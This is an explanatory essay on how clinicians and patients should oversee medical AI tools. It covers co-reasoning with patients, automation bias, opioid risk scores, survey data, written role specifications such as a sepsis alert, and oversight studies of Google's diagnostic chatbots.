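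Many clinicians already aim for shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose together using the best available evidence. The doctor explains the options and helps the patient form an informed preference. Salloch and Eriksen support this but think it gives the patient too small a part. A preference can't be true or false, but a patient treated as a fellow worker also makes claims about the facts, which the doctor may learn from. Salloch and Eriksen think doctors and patients should empower each other.

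Shared decision-making and co-reasoning involve the patient at different stages. In shared decision-making, the endocrinologist might explain the flag, describe a biopsy and a later scan, and ask which the patient would prefer. The patient helps weigh the options and choose, but the diagnosis stays with the doctor and the tool. In co-reasoning, the patient can also question whether the flag is right.

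The contrast is somewhat overdrawn. Doctors have always taken histories, which means treating patients as people who know things, and good shared decision-making leaves room for awkward questions. But the point matters more now, because an AI image reader can suggest a diagnosis before anyone has spoken to the patient, and a clinic could skip a conversation that was once hard to avoid.

### Could a patient's questions reduce automation bias?

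According to the reviews that Salloch and Eriksen cite, warning clinicians about automation bias has had little success, and so has making them more accountable. Experience of the software's failures helps somewhat, but mostly with the kind of advice that failed. Salloch and Eriksen suggest that patients could succeed where these measures haven't. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The clinician expects the patient to ask for reasons, but can't predict the exact questions.
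2. "The software recommended it" is a poor answer, so the clinician looks for an independent justification.
3. This means going back to the scan, the history and the test results, which the software should display next to its recommendation.
4. If the evidence doesn't support the recommendation, the clinician has a chance to notice before acting on it.

The first step in the chain comes from research on accountability, which found that people reason more carefully when they know they must give reasons but don't know which kind. Salloch and Eriksen did not test the whole chain or cite an experiment in which patients questioned doctors about an AI recommendation, so the mechanism is a plausible hypothesis for now.

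Their own evidence also gives a reason to doubt it. If accountability has done little against automation bias, accountability to a patient may not work either. But the type of accountability may matter. In their 1999 review of the psychological research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience is reasonably well informed, wants accuracy, cares about how they reached the decision and has a legitimate reason to ask.

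Patients have good reason to ask questions and want accurate answers. But many know little about thyroid scans, and if a patient is obviously afraid of needles, the doctor can guess their view and may want to please them. A doctor who accepts the AI's flag a few days before seeing the patient may also use the conversation to defend the decision instead of testing it. Many radiologists never meet the patient.

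Patients' questions might introduce errors, because a doctor who has to give an independent opinion may reject a correct AI recommendation. Researchers could test this directly by giving doctors AI advice that is wrong in a known share of cases and having actors, playing patients, ask for reasons in half of the consultations. They would need to count both the correct recommendations that doctors rejected and the wrong ones that doctors accepted.

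### Integrating principles

O'Neill also proposes integrating principles that seem to conflict, which means looking for an act that satisfies them all. She rejects the usual advice to weigh them against each other, because they have no common unit and more of one doesn't make up for less of another. For example, a surgeon who obtains consent perfectly and then operates badly has still failed the patient.

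She compares this to solving equations. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 has infinitely many solutions, but adding *x* − *y* = 2 leaves only *x* = 6 and *y* = 4. Similarly, each principle rules out some acts, and together they may leave only a few. The principles also help define one another. For example, what counts as adequate consent depends partly on how urgent the treatment is.

In an emergency, surgeons operate on an unconscious patient without consent. Salloch and Eriksen describe this as recognising a limit of the principle of consent, although the patient's welfare seems to outweigh the principle. In their account, the principle keeps its importance, but the things it normally protects, such as the patient's chance to refuse, are not at stake in the usual way.

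#### Explainability and accuracy

Their main example is a supposed conflict between how well people can explain an AI system and how well it performs. The most accurate models are often complex and hard to explain, so a hospital may think it has to choose between accuracy and explainability. Van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 on two citizens' juries, panels of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate. The jurors valued explainability less in health care than in other fields, especially when they had to weigh it against accuracy. One might conclude that explainability isn't very important in medicine.

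Salloch and Eriksen reply that this assumes everyone means the same thing by "explanation", an account of the factors behind a particular output. A patient may only need to know that the system detects patterns, that experts labelled the data it learned from, and that the designers adjusted it to avoid missing cancers. A hospital can explain this much about even a very complex model, so most of the conflict between explainability and accuracy disappears. On this view, explainability matters as much as before, but its meaning depends on who needs the explanation, and patients should help to work out what it means for them.

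The argument works better for explaining a tool than for explaining a result. Every patient in the thyroid clinic, including those with false alarms, would hear the same account, and it would not help anyone spot a false alarm. Salloch and Eriksen also write that an explanation succeeds if it establishes trust. This standard is too easy to meet, because a smooth but empty explanation can also establish trust. Elsewhere they mention a better standard, contestability, which means that patients can use what they learn to challenge the system.

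Even if contestability is the standard, a hospital may have to choose between contestability and accuracy. Suppose one tool classifies 95% of nodules correctly but gives no reasons, while another classifies 92% correctly and marks the features that led to its result. Among 1,000 nodules, the first tool makes 50 errors and the second makes 80. The second tool can match the first overall only if the marked features help doctors and patients correct at least 30 more errors, net of any new ones they introduce. A hospital could measure whether they do. If they don't, it has to give up some accuracy or some contestability.

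Salloch and Eriksen accept that integration doesn't resolve every conflict and that reasonable people will disagree about the trade-offs that remain. They favour hospital committees that include patients or their advocates, health workers and administrators to deliberate about which systems to use. This seems sensible, but someone still has to weigh the trade-offs, and in the hardest cases a committee does some of this in advance.

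### When a score contradicts the patient

There is also a moral argument for listening to patients, even if their questions don't reduce errors. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that people can be wronged as knowers. This happens, for instance, when a listener gives someone's word less credit than it deserves because of a prejudice about their race or accent. The speaker may suffer practical harm, but the listener has also failed to respect them as someone who knows things.

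Giorgia Pozzi applied this idea to opioid risk scores in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023). American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and software can use these records to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Pozzi argues that doctors may treat such a score as a measure of whether the patient is trustworthy. If a patient with a high score reports severe pain, the doctor may suspect that they are seeking drugs. The patient may then go without pain relief and also be believed less about their own symptoms. Pozzi adds that the scores can worsen social inequalities.

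The journalist Maia Szalavitz described a case like this in *Wired* in 2021. A woman she calls Kathryn was in hospital with severe pain from endometriosis when the staff stopped her opioids and sent her home. Her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient, citing a report from NarxCare, a system that produces such scores. Kathryn eventually found a likely explanation. Vets had prescribed controlled drugs for her dogs, and the prescriptions were in the database under her name.

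The dogs are much like Meehl's broken leg. Kathryn was in the best position to mention them, and her doctors could have learned about them by going through the record with her.

A doctor shouldn't always believe the patient over the score. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 pain patients will misuse opioids, and that a score flags 80% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950. It flags 40 + 95 = 135 patients, of whom 40, or about 30%, will misuse the drugs. A doctor who assumes that every flagged patient will misuse opioids will be wrong about roughly 70% of them. But 30% is six times the overall rate of 5%, so the doctor shouldn't ignore the flag. An explanation that the doctor can check may change these odds a lot. A denial alone changes them only a little, because people who intend to misuse the drugs will usually deny it too.

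How much weight to give a patient's word also depends on what the patient is talking about. Patients know best how much pain they are in, but they have no such advantage in predicting whether they will become addicted. Letting an addiction-risk score count against a patient's report of pain is the clearest injustice, because a list of past prescriptions contains almost no information about how much pain the patient is in today.

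Salloch and Eriksen point to a similar danger in psychiatry, where some tools infer a person's mental state from digital data, such as how they use their phone. A psychiatrist might believe the tool over a patient who says they feel fine. The patient is often the better judge, but some illnesses make it hard for people to recognise that they are ill.

### Does co-reasoning ask too much?

Co-reasoning can be difficult or impossible because consultations are short and some patients are confused, unconscious or very young. Salloch and Eriksen reply that doctors and patients already reason together to some extent, so they are not asking for something entirely new. They add that clinicians have to integrate co-reasoning with other principles, such as efficiency. This makes the proposal more realistic but also easier to neglect, because a busy hospital could allow only thirty seconds for co-reasoning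 and justify this on grounds of efficiency.

They admit that the proposal is vague, but say this is deliberate because clinics differ. One may need a checklist, another a change to the software, and a third a programme to educate patients. But their original complaint was that nobody had defined the job of the human in the loop, and a hospital that adopted co-reasoning would still have to define it. The thyroid clinic, for instance, could require the endocrinologist to mention the flag, give an independent reading with reasons, and ask whether anything in the patient's past might explain the result. The clinic could then check whether the endocrinologist had done this.

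Another worry is that co-reasoning shifts responsibility onto patients. Salloch and Eriksen respond with a distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson. People are answerable if others can ask them for reasons, and accountable if they are liable to sanctions when things go wrong. Salloch and Eriksen want patients to help give and test reasons without taking on added liability for the outcome.

This deals with the blame, but asking questions still takes effort. Someone who has just heard the word "cancer" may not want to question anybody. If questions make care safer, patients who are confident, fluent and used to disagreeing with professionals will benefit most. Clinics could reduce this unfairness by having doctors offer their reasons to every patient, including those who don't ask.

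### What patients say they want

Surveys from 2026 suggest that most Americans want a human to check medical AI, but provide less evidence about what they want that person to do. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June. For each of eight tasks, respondents could accept AI alone, accept it with a final human review, or reject it. For translation, 52% chose AI with human review, 26% AI alone and 12% no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI and 5% accepted AI alone. About half or more were open to AI analysing scans and laboratory tests if a human reviewed the results.

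Pew also asked how people would feel if their own provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. According to the news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 60% would be uncomfortable, 30% would be comfortable and 10% were unsure. Among people with higher incomes, 43% would be comfortable, compared with 22% of those with lower incomes. Doctors would probably review the AI's recommendations, but only 26% of people had high confidence in how doctors would handle AI, while 34% had some and 25% had little or none.

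A Gallup survey seems to show the opposite. Over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). The wording probably explains part of the difference. Gallup's question gives AI a larger role than Pew's by having it make the decision, but it also mentions a safeguard. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, found that only one in four Americans were comfortable with their doctor using AI.

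If the possibility of an override reassures people, hospitals have a duty to make it more than a formality. Pew's "final review" could mean a careful second reading or a single click, and the respondents who chose it may have understood it in quite different ways.

People also seem to care who makes a decision, not just how accurate it is. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults in which 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust medicines. This need not rule out dosing formulas, because a doctor can use one, explain the result and take responsibility for it.

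Other questions in Pew's June survey come closer to co-reasoning. *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that 72% thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them when they use AI, and 81% wanted to know if AI was making a diagnosis. Disclosure has to come first, because patients can't question a flag they have never heard about. Pew Research Center also found that 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care. However, some patients may want a say over whether their doctor uses AI but prefer to leave interpreting its output to the doctor.

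## The case for stating which decisions the human must make

A patient who leaves the interpretation of an AI's output to the doctor assumes that the doctor has that job, and has the time and information to do it. Hospitals can check this by writing a role specification, a statement of who decides what, when, with what information and with what authority when an AI tool is used. The argument for requiring one runs roughly as follows:

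1. People put a human in the loop for several different purposes.
2. Each purpose needs different information, time, skill and authority.
3. If nobody states the purpose, habit and workload settle what the human does.
4. A role that habit and workload have settled will often fail to serve the purpose people had in mind.
5. So whoever deploys an AI tool should state the human's role before using it on patients.

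The conclusion also relies on the assumption that writing a role down changes what people do. The list leaves this assumption out, and there is less evidence for it than for the rest.

### Nine reasons to involve a human

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) found that policymakers who require human involvement rarely explain what they want the person to do. The paper lists nine roles, which can overlap. It explains what a person needs to correct errors and to give reasons, and when it is fair to hold someone responsible. The other needs in the table follow from its descriptions of the roles.

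| Role | A medical example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Rejecting a false alarm from the thyroid tool | Facts or skill that the tool lacks, and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | Taking over when the software fails | Skills kept in practice, and a way to switch the tool off |
| Justificatory | Explaining to a patient why they need no biopsy | Insight into the tool's output, but no power to change it |
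| Dignitary | Hearing a patient's own account before a serious decision | Time with the patient |
| Accountability | Answering a complaint about a missed cancer | Enough power, information and time to have made the decision |
| Stand-in | Signing a form to show that some check exists | A signature |
| Friction | Approving AI-written prescriptions one at a time, to slow the system down | Authority to hold things up |
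| "Warm body" | Keeping a radiologist in work | A job |
| Interface | Turning "I had a funny turn" into terms the software accepts | Fluency in both languages |

The corrective role alone covers several tasks. A person may catch a plain mistake, counteract a bias in the data, or adjust a sound recommendation to an unusual patient. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows about the refusal can correct it.

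They also describe a case from outside medicine where human correction seems to have mattered a lot. Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed, and a process that still gets 44% of accusations wrong is not a working safeguard.

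Whether involving a doctor in AI decisions succeeds depends on the role the hospital wants the doctor to play. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, reports that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. That finding counts against involving a doctor to make diagnoses more accurate, but it matters much less if the hospital wants someone who can give the patient reasons for a decision.

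People can also present one purpose as another. Because doctors value their jobs, Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which emphasises assisting people over replacing them. Crootof and colleagues don't object to protecting jobs, but they want that aim stated openly. A regulator who only wanted fewer errors could demand better software instead.

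### What the overseer needs

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed four conditions for effective oversight in a 2026 commentary, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises. The overseer needs:

- knowledge of the system;
- time to assess its outputs;
- authority to challenge its recommendations;
- the practical ability to intervene.

A clinician can have the authority to overrule a system without being able to do so. Suppose the thyroid system books biopsies by itself and the endocrinologist has the authority to cancel them. If only a clerk can change bookings, and the clerk leaves at five, the endocrinologist can't stop a biopsy that the system books that evening for eight the next morning.

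The four conditions suit a person whose job is to catch errors. Someone who only has to explain a decision doesn't need the ability to intervene. The list also leaves out knowledge of the patient, which is often the human's main advantage. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, mention the "end of the bed" test, in which a clinician judges how ill someone is by looking at them.

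One person will rarely meet all the conditions. Dennstädt and colleagues write that a hospital's oversight staff must have the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate a high-risk system. A ward nurse can't adapt a model, so the hospital has to divide the work among several people.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) show how oversight might be divided for software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags and makes the urgent decisions. A senior radiologist audits those decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the loss of accuracy that can follow when patients or equipment change. The doctor on duty would struggle to notice drift, because a few extra errors a month look like bad luck to someone who sees only a few flags. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate oversight of single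 outputs from oversight of the system over time, and add a third layer for legal compliance. In their view, someone has to assign people to these roles and train them.

### What fills an unstated role

UK National Health Service guidance requires a human to make the final decision when a service uses AI. Habli and colleagues argue that many software companies meet this requirement by adding a clinician to the end of the process as a "bolt-on". The clinician can then check everything, which repeats much of the work the AI was supposed to save, or check less and trust the software, and the guidance doesn't specify which the clinician should do.

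If nobody states which decisions the human must make, workload may determine them. Suppose a radiologist reports 80 scans in an eight-hour day, at six minutes each. The hospital buys an AI tool and raises the target to 160. The radiologist now has three minutes per scan and can't read each one as before, so the job has changed from reading scans to checking the AI's readings, without anyone having to decide that it should. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning AI outputs, and that human oversight in health care has become more of a symbolic reassurance than a protection.

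Crootof and colleagues give a starker example of unclear roles, the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the captain, who had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations by accident. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one.

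Written roles might not have prevented the accident, since the sailors were mistaken about which station had control at that moment. A readable display would probably have helped more. The Navy later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical throttles and wheels. The case therefore supports the premise that unclear roles cause harm, but gives little support to the idea that putting roles in writing prevents it.

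Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, call a choice about a tool's purpose, threshold, population or priorities an "unclaimed decision" if nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it publicly. The probability at which the thyroid tool flags a nodule is a likely example. The developer chose it, the regulator cleared the product, the clinic bought it and the endocrinologist works with it, but a patient who asked why it wasn't higher might find that nobody felt obliged to answer.

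### Stating what the tool is for

Nobody can specify the human's role without knowing what the tool does and where it works. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compares AI models to drugs. A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients, and otherwise can be useless or fatal. The paper argues that developers should likewise test and describe an intervention ensemble, meaning the AI model together with the knowledge, practices and procedures needed for it to benefit patients.

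Their main example is IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the disease is more than mild. The ensemble has six elements:

1. **Use case.** IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The hope is that they will reach a specialist sooner and lose less sight, but the trial did not test this.
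2. **Task and outcome.** After a positive result, the software recommends referral to an eye specialist. After a negative one, it recommends another screening later.
3. **Performance threshold.** The developers set minimums of 75% for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the system detects, and 77.5% for specificity, the share of other patients that it clears. It reached 87% and 90%. Earlier studies had put ophthalmologists' sensitivity at 33% to 73% under similar conditions.
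4. **Performance across groups.** The trial found no significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex, and slightly higher specificity in people over 65.
5. **Use parameters and limits.** The results apply to a particular camera and procedure, with operators who had four hours of training.
6. **Monitoring.** McCradden and colleagues found no published plan for checking the system's performance after its launch.

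These details affect what the people who work with the tool should do. In the trial, about 24% of patients had the disease. Of 1,000 such patients, 240 have it and the system detects about 209 of them. It also flags 76 of the 760 who don't, so about 73% of positive results are correct. In a clinic where only 10% have the disease, the same system would flag 87 of every 1,000 patients correctly and 90 wrongly. A doctor there should tell patients that a positive result is about as likely to be wrong as right.

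The clinic also needs a single interval for booking the next screening. McCradden and colleagues give six months in their text but 12 months in their table, which is probably a slip.

None of the six elements in McCradden and colleagues' framework requires anyone to name a person. The task element covers how outputs should enter clinical decisions, but a developer could complete it without deciding who tells the patient or who notices when the patient misses the specialist appointment. A role specification names those people. McCradden and colleagues say they had not yet tested whether their framework improves care.

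### A specification for a sepsis alert

Hospitals already use software to warn of sepsis. In this invented example, the software recalculates the risk for each adult on the medical wards every 15 minutes, using vital signs and laboratory results, and sends an alert when the risk passes a threshold. A real hospital would have to set the times to suit its own staff and guidelines.

| Question | Specification |
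|---|---|
| What are the humans for? | Correcting the alert with facts from the bedside, and deciding on treatment |
| Who receives it? | The patient's nurse and the ward doctor on call, at the same time |
| What do they decide? | The nurse decides whether the readings are right. The doctor decides whether infection is a likely cause, and whether to start antibiotics now, test first or do neither |
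| By when? | The nurse repeats the vital signs within 15 minutes. The doctor acknowledges the alert within 15 minutes, sees the patient within 30 and decides within 60 |
| On what information? | The alert shows the risk, the readings that raised it and any missing data. The doctor examines the patient, looks for other causes such as bleeding, and checks for agreed limits on treatment |
| What may they do? | The doctor may order tests and antibiotics, call intensive care, or decline and silence the alert for up to six hours. The nurse may call the rapid response team at any time |
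| What do they record? | The time the doctor saw the patient, the decision and the main reason. If the doctor declines, the reason must include a finding from the examination or the record |
| Who steps in? | If the doctor has not acknowledged the alert after 15 minutes, it goes to the rapid response team. If the software fails, nurses return to the usual early-warning chart |
| Who oversees the alert itself? | A named senior doctor reviews missed cases and false alarms every month, is responsible for the threshold and can switch the alert off |

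The hospital should add that staff who suspect sepsis must act without waiting for an alert. Otherwise they may start to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine, and so leave the software to make a decision that nobody assigned to it.

Writing down which decisions a doctor must make lets the hospital check whether the doctor has time to make them. Suppose one doctor covers 80 patients on a 12-hour night shift and needs 30 minutes for each alert. If the software flags 5% of patients a night, the doctor spends two hours on four alerts. At a lower threshold that flags 20%, the doctor spends eight hours on 16 alerts, which leaves four hours for all other work. The hospital would have to raise the threshold, add staff or give nurses more of the assessment. If its policy said only that a clinician reviews every alert, it might not discover the problem until doctors had stopped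 going to the bedside to assess patients.

### A tested division of labour

Google has tested a fairly exact division of work between an AI and a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, an adaptation of the company's diagnostic system, AMIE. It questions patients by text chat but may not give individual medical advice, meaning any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. A second program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites those that contain such advice.

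g-AMIE then writes a structured note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these next to the full transcript and edits them. The physician can send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, and no advice reaches the patient until the physician authorises it. This can happen hours later, so nobody has to watch the chat.

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each case ran three times: once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 physicians early in their careers, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who assess and treat patients but are not doctors. Like g-AMIE, these clinicians were not allowed to give advice. Twenty physicians with more experience oversaw the cases without knowing who had taken the history, and 19 others rated the results. An AI grader compared the diagnoses with the known answers.

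| Result | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Raters judged overall quality favourably after oversight | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
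| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. The comparison with the human groups is less informative because they had no training in this unusual way of working, and doctors normally form and discuss a diagnosis while they take the history. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how clinicians perform in practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors.

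The last row of the table matters most for human oversight. In the 60 g-AMIE cases, the physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in about 4, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. The physicians had the transcript, the authority and a button to stop the advice from going out, yet on average they made the diagnoses slightly worse. This may be partly statistical, because an already good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to get better. The overseers and the raters may also have disagreed about what a good note looks like.

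But the physicians did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had invented. Their edits also tended to improve the follow-up plans, though they tended to worsen the choice of tests. This suggests a narrower role, in which the physician checks the note against the transcript, reviews the follow-up and changes a diagnosis or test only for a stated reason. Nobody has tested this role. The physicians in the study had clear authority, but their instructions were too general to make clear what they should look for.

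#### AMIE with real patients

A later study used a different arrangement. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had AMIE interview 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to raise with their clinician. A physician watched every chat live and had to stop it if:

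- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- the conversation with the AI caused significant distress;
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. A different clinician received the transcript and a summary, then saw the patient and made the decisions.

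The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 chats, which is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded raters found its management plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. A hospital could hardly afford to have a physician watch every chat, so this role makes most sense temporarily, while staff learn how the system fails.

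### Separating the tasks in radiology

In both Google studies a physician still looks at every case. Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol want radiologists to share less of the work with AI. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists who read images with AI assistance often do worse than expected. Sometimes they defer too much to the AI, and sometimes they dismiss its correct findings, which he calls automation neglect.

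In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Rajpurkar and Topol proposed "role separation", in which the AI and the radiologist do different parts of the work. The AI could assemble the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or the radiologist could go first and leave the AI to draft the report. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a third model, in which the AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and they work together on the rest, depending on how complex and clear the images are.

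Dividing the cases removes automation bias from the scans that the AI handles alone, because no human reads them, but it also means that no human can catch the AI's mistakes on those scans. Habli and colleagues discuss a similar pattern called decision referral, in which software makes only the decisions that developers can show are safe, and clinicians make the rest. This makes the human's role clear, but the hospital has to divide the cases correctly, and somebody has to audit the ones that the AI handles.

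Habli and colleagues add that the AI may save less work than it appears to, because it handles the easiest cases. Suppose 400 of 1,000 X-rays are plainly normal and take a radiologist one minute each, while the other 600 take four minutes each. An AI that handles the 400 removes 40% of the cases but only 400 of 2,800 minutes, or about 14% of the work.

In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar said the conversation would change once AI could manage the range of tasks a senior trainee handles, but that "we're not there yet". That assessment dates from mid-2025 and may not hold for long. He also called for new ways to certify such systems, perhaps through independent bodies. Role separation needs certification more than ordinary assistance does, because no radiologist checks the AI's work before it affects the patient.

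### Can anyone specify judgement?

If Kant was right that rules can't determine how they should be applied, a role specification can't determine what a good decision is. One might conclude that hospitals should choose good clinicians and leave the decisions to them.

A specification can assign a decision without dictating the answer. A court's rules set out who decides whether the defendant is guilty, what evidence they may consider and how sure they must be, but leave the verdict to them. Brodeur and colleagues' list does the same. A patient's request to stop is easy to recognise, whereas "potential for clinical harm" leaves the physician to judge what might be harmful. The list still makes clear that this physician must make that judgement during the chat and can end the chat.

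The boundaries of a role will remain somewhat vague. Vedadi and colleagues had three raters mark individual medical advice in 1,309 turns of earlier AI conversations, and the raters agreed on only 80%. In one of the test cases, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could be a recommendation for this patient or just part of taking a history. A specification can't remove every such case, but it can name someone to settle them.

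The objection does apply to specifications that are too narrow. Crootof and colleagues value humans partly for their ability to bend a rule or consider a factor that the designers thought irrelevant. A nurse who believes they may make only the listed decisions is less useful than one with no list. Specifications should therefore set minimum duties and leave staff free to do more, as the sepsis example does by letting the nurse call the rapid response team at any time.

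### Box-ticking

Busy staff can turn any required check into a formality. The ward doctor could open the alert, choose "other cause likely" from a menu and move on. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop already have only a stand-in role. A written specification could make this worse by giving the hospital a document to show inspectors. Liu and Liu likewise warn, of their own proposals, that completing an audit checklist does not amount to public authorisation.

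The g-AMIE results strengthen this worry because those physicians edited the notes carefully and found the work demanding, yet still didn't reliably improve the diagnoses. A clear role is therefore not enough to make oversight effective, but it does make failure easier to detect. Vedadi and colleagues could count helpful and harmful edits because they knew what each physician had received and changed. In the sepsis example, the hospital could compare the recorded reasons with what later happened to the patients. It could also see whether doctors were declining most alerts within seconds of opening them, which would mean they weren't examining the patients first.

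Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation and use it safely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He considers this a deeper problem than bad paperwork. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) explains that regulators and accreditation laboratories can do some of the governing centrally and hospitals can do some locally, but much of it falls to whichever clinician is in the room.

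This is a good reason not to use specifications to load more duties onto clinicians, but it isn't a reason to avoid writing them. A hospital that lists what the night doctor would need to do a check, and finds that it can't provide it, has learned that the night doctor shouldn't have that job. It could then move the check to a specialist team, ask for stronger evidence about the software or decide not to buy the software.

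### Roles that drift

People change how they use a tool once they have it. Habli and colleagues warn of "scope creep", in which staff use a device approved for screening or triage to make diagnoses. This could happen with the sepsis alert if doctors began to treat it as proof of infection, or its absence as proof of health. Skills can also fade. A nurse who has relied on the software for three years may be slow with the early-warning chart when the software fails, and so unable to fill the role the specification assigns.

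So a specification that is accurate on the first day can be wrong a year later. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen want hospitals to apply their four conditions from procurement until they retire the system. Liu and Liu propose reviews that start automatically when there is an important change in the model, supplier, data, patients, workflow or degree of autonomy. They also want a named person outside the team that runs the tool to be able to demand a review, since the people who introduced a system may be slow to admit that its use has changed.

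Those triggers would miss gradual changes in habit, which don't happen on a particular date. For the sepsis alert, the hospital could add a few measurable triggers, such as a rise in the share of alerts that doctors silence or in the time they take to reach the bedside. A review can change the original rules rather than restore them. If nurses have started checking patients before the doctor arrives, and treatment starts sooner as a result, the hospital should update the specification to match and give those nurses the time and authority to do the checks.

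## When the clinician and the AI disagree

A role specification can authorise a doctor to override an AI tool, but the doctor still has to decide when to do so. More accurate software doesn't remove this problem, because a tool can only correct a doctor's mistakes by sometimes disagreeing with the doctor. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that physicians do not know how to use advice that conflicts with what they already believe, even when it could lead them to the right answer.

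Ethicists and philosophers have discussed three general ways for a doctor to respond when they disagree with an AI. The doctor can defer to the AI, adopting its recommendation instead of their own view because they think the AI is more reliable. The doctor can also overrule the AI or ask another doctor. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, apply all three to an invented case and find each inadequate.

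### A small clot in the lung

In one case, a 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in one of the lung's smaller arteries.

Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant such as heparin, which stops clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. A clot as small as this one may not need treatment, especially in someone who bleeds easily. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

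The hospital has an AI system called PE-TER (also invented), which recommends treatments about as well as clinicians do and has been in routine use for over five years. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences.

### Deferring to the AI

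Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, give the most direct argument for deferring to AI. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt an expert's reading, because the expert knows more and is right more often. If an AI system knows more than the expert and is right more often, the expert should adopt its reading for the same reason. Bjerring and Busch call this a *prima facie* obligation, meaning that it holds unless something else outweighs it. Their argument is about future systems, which they assume are more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than any human practitioner.

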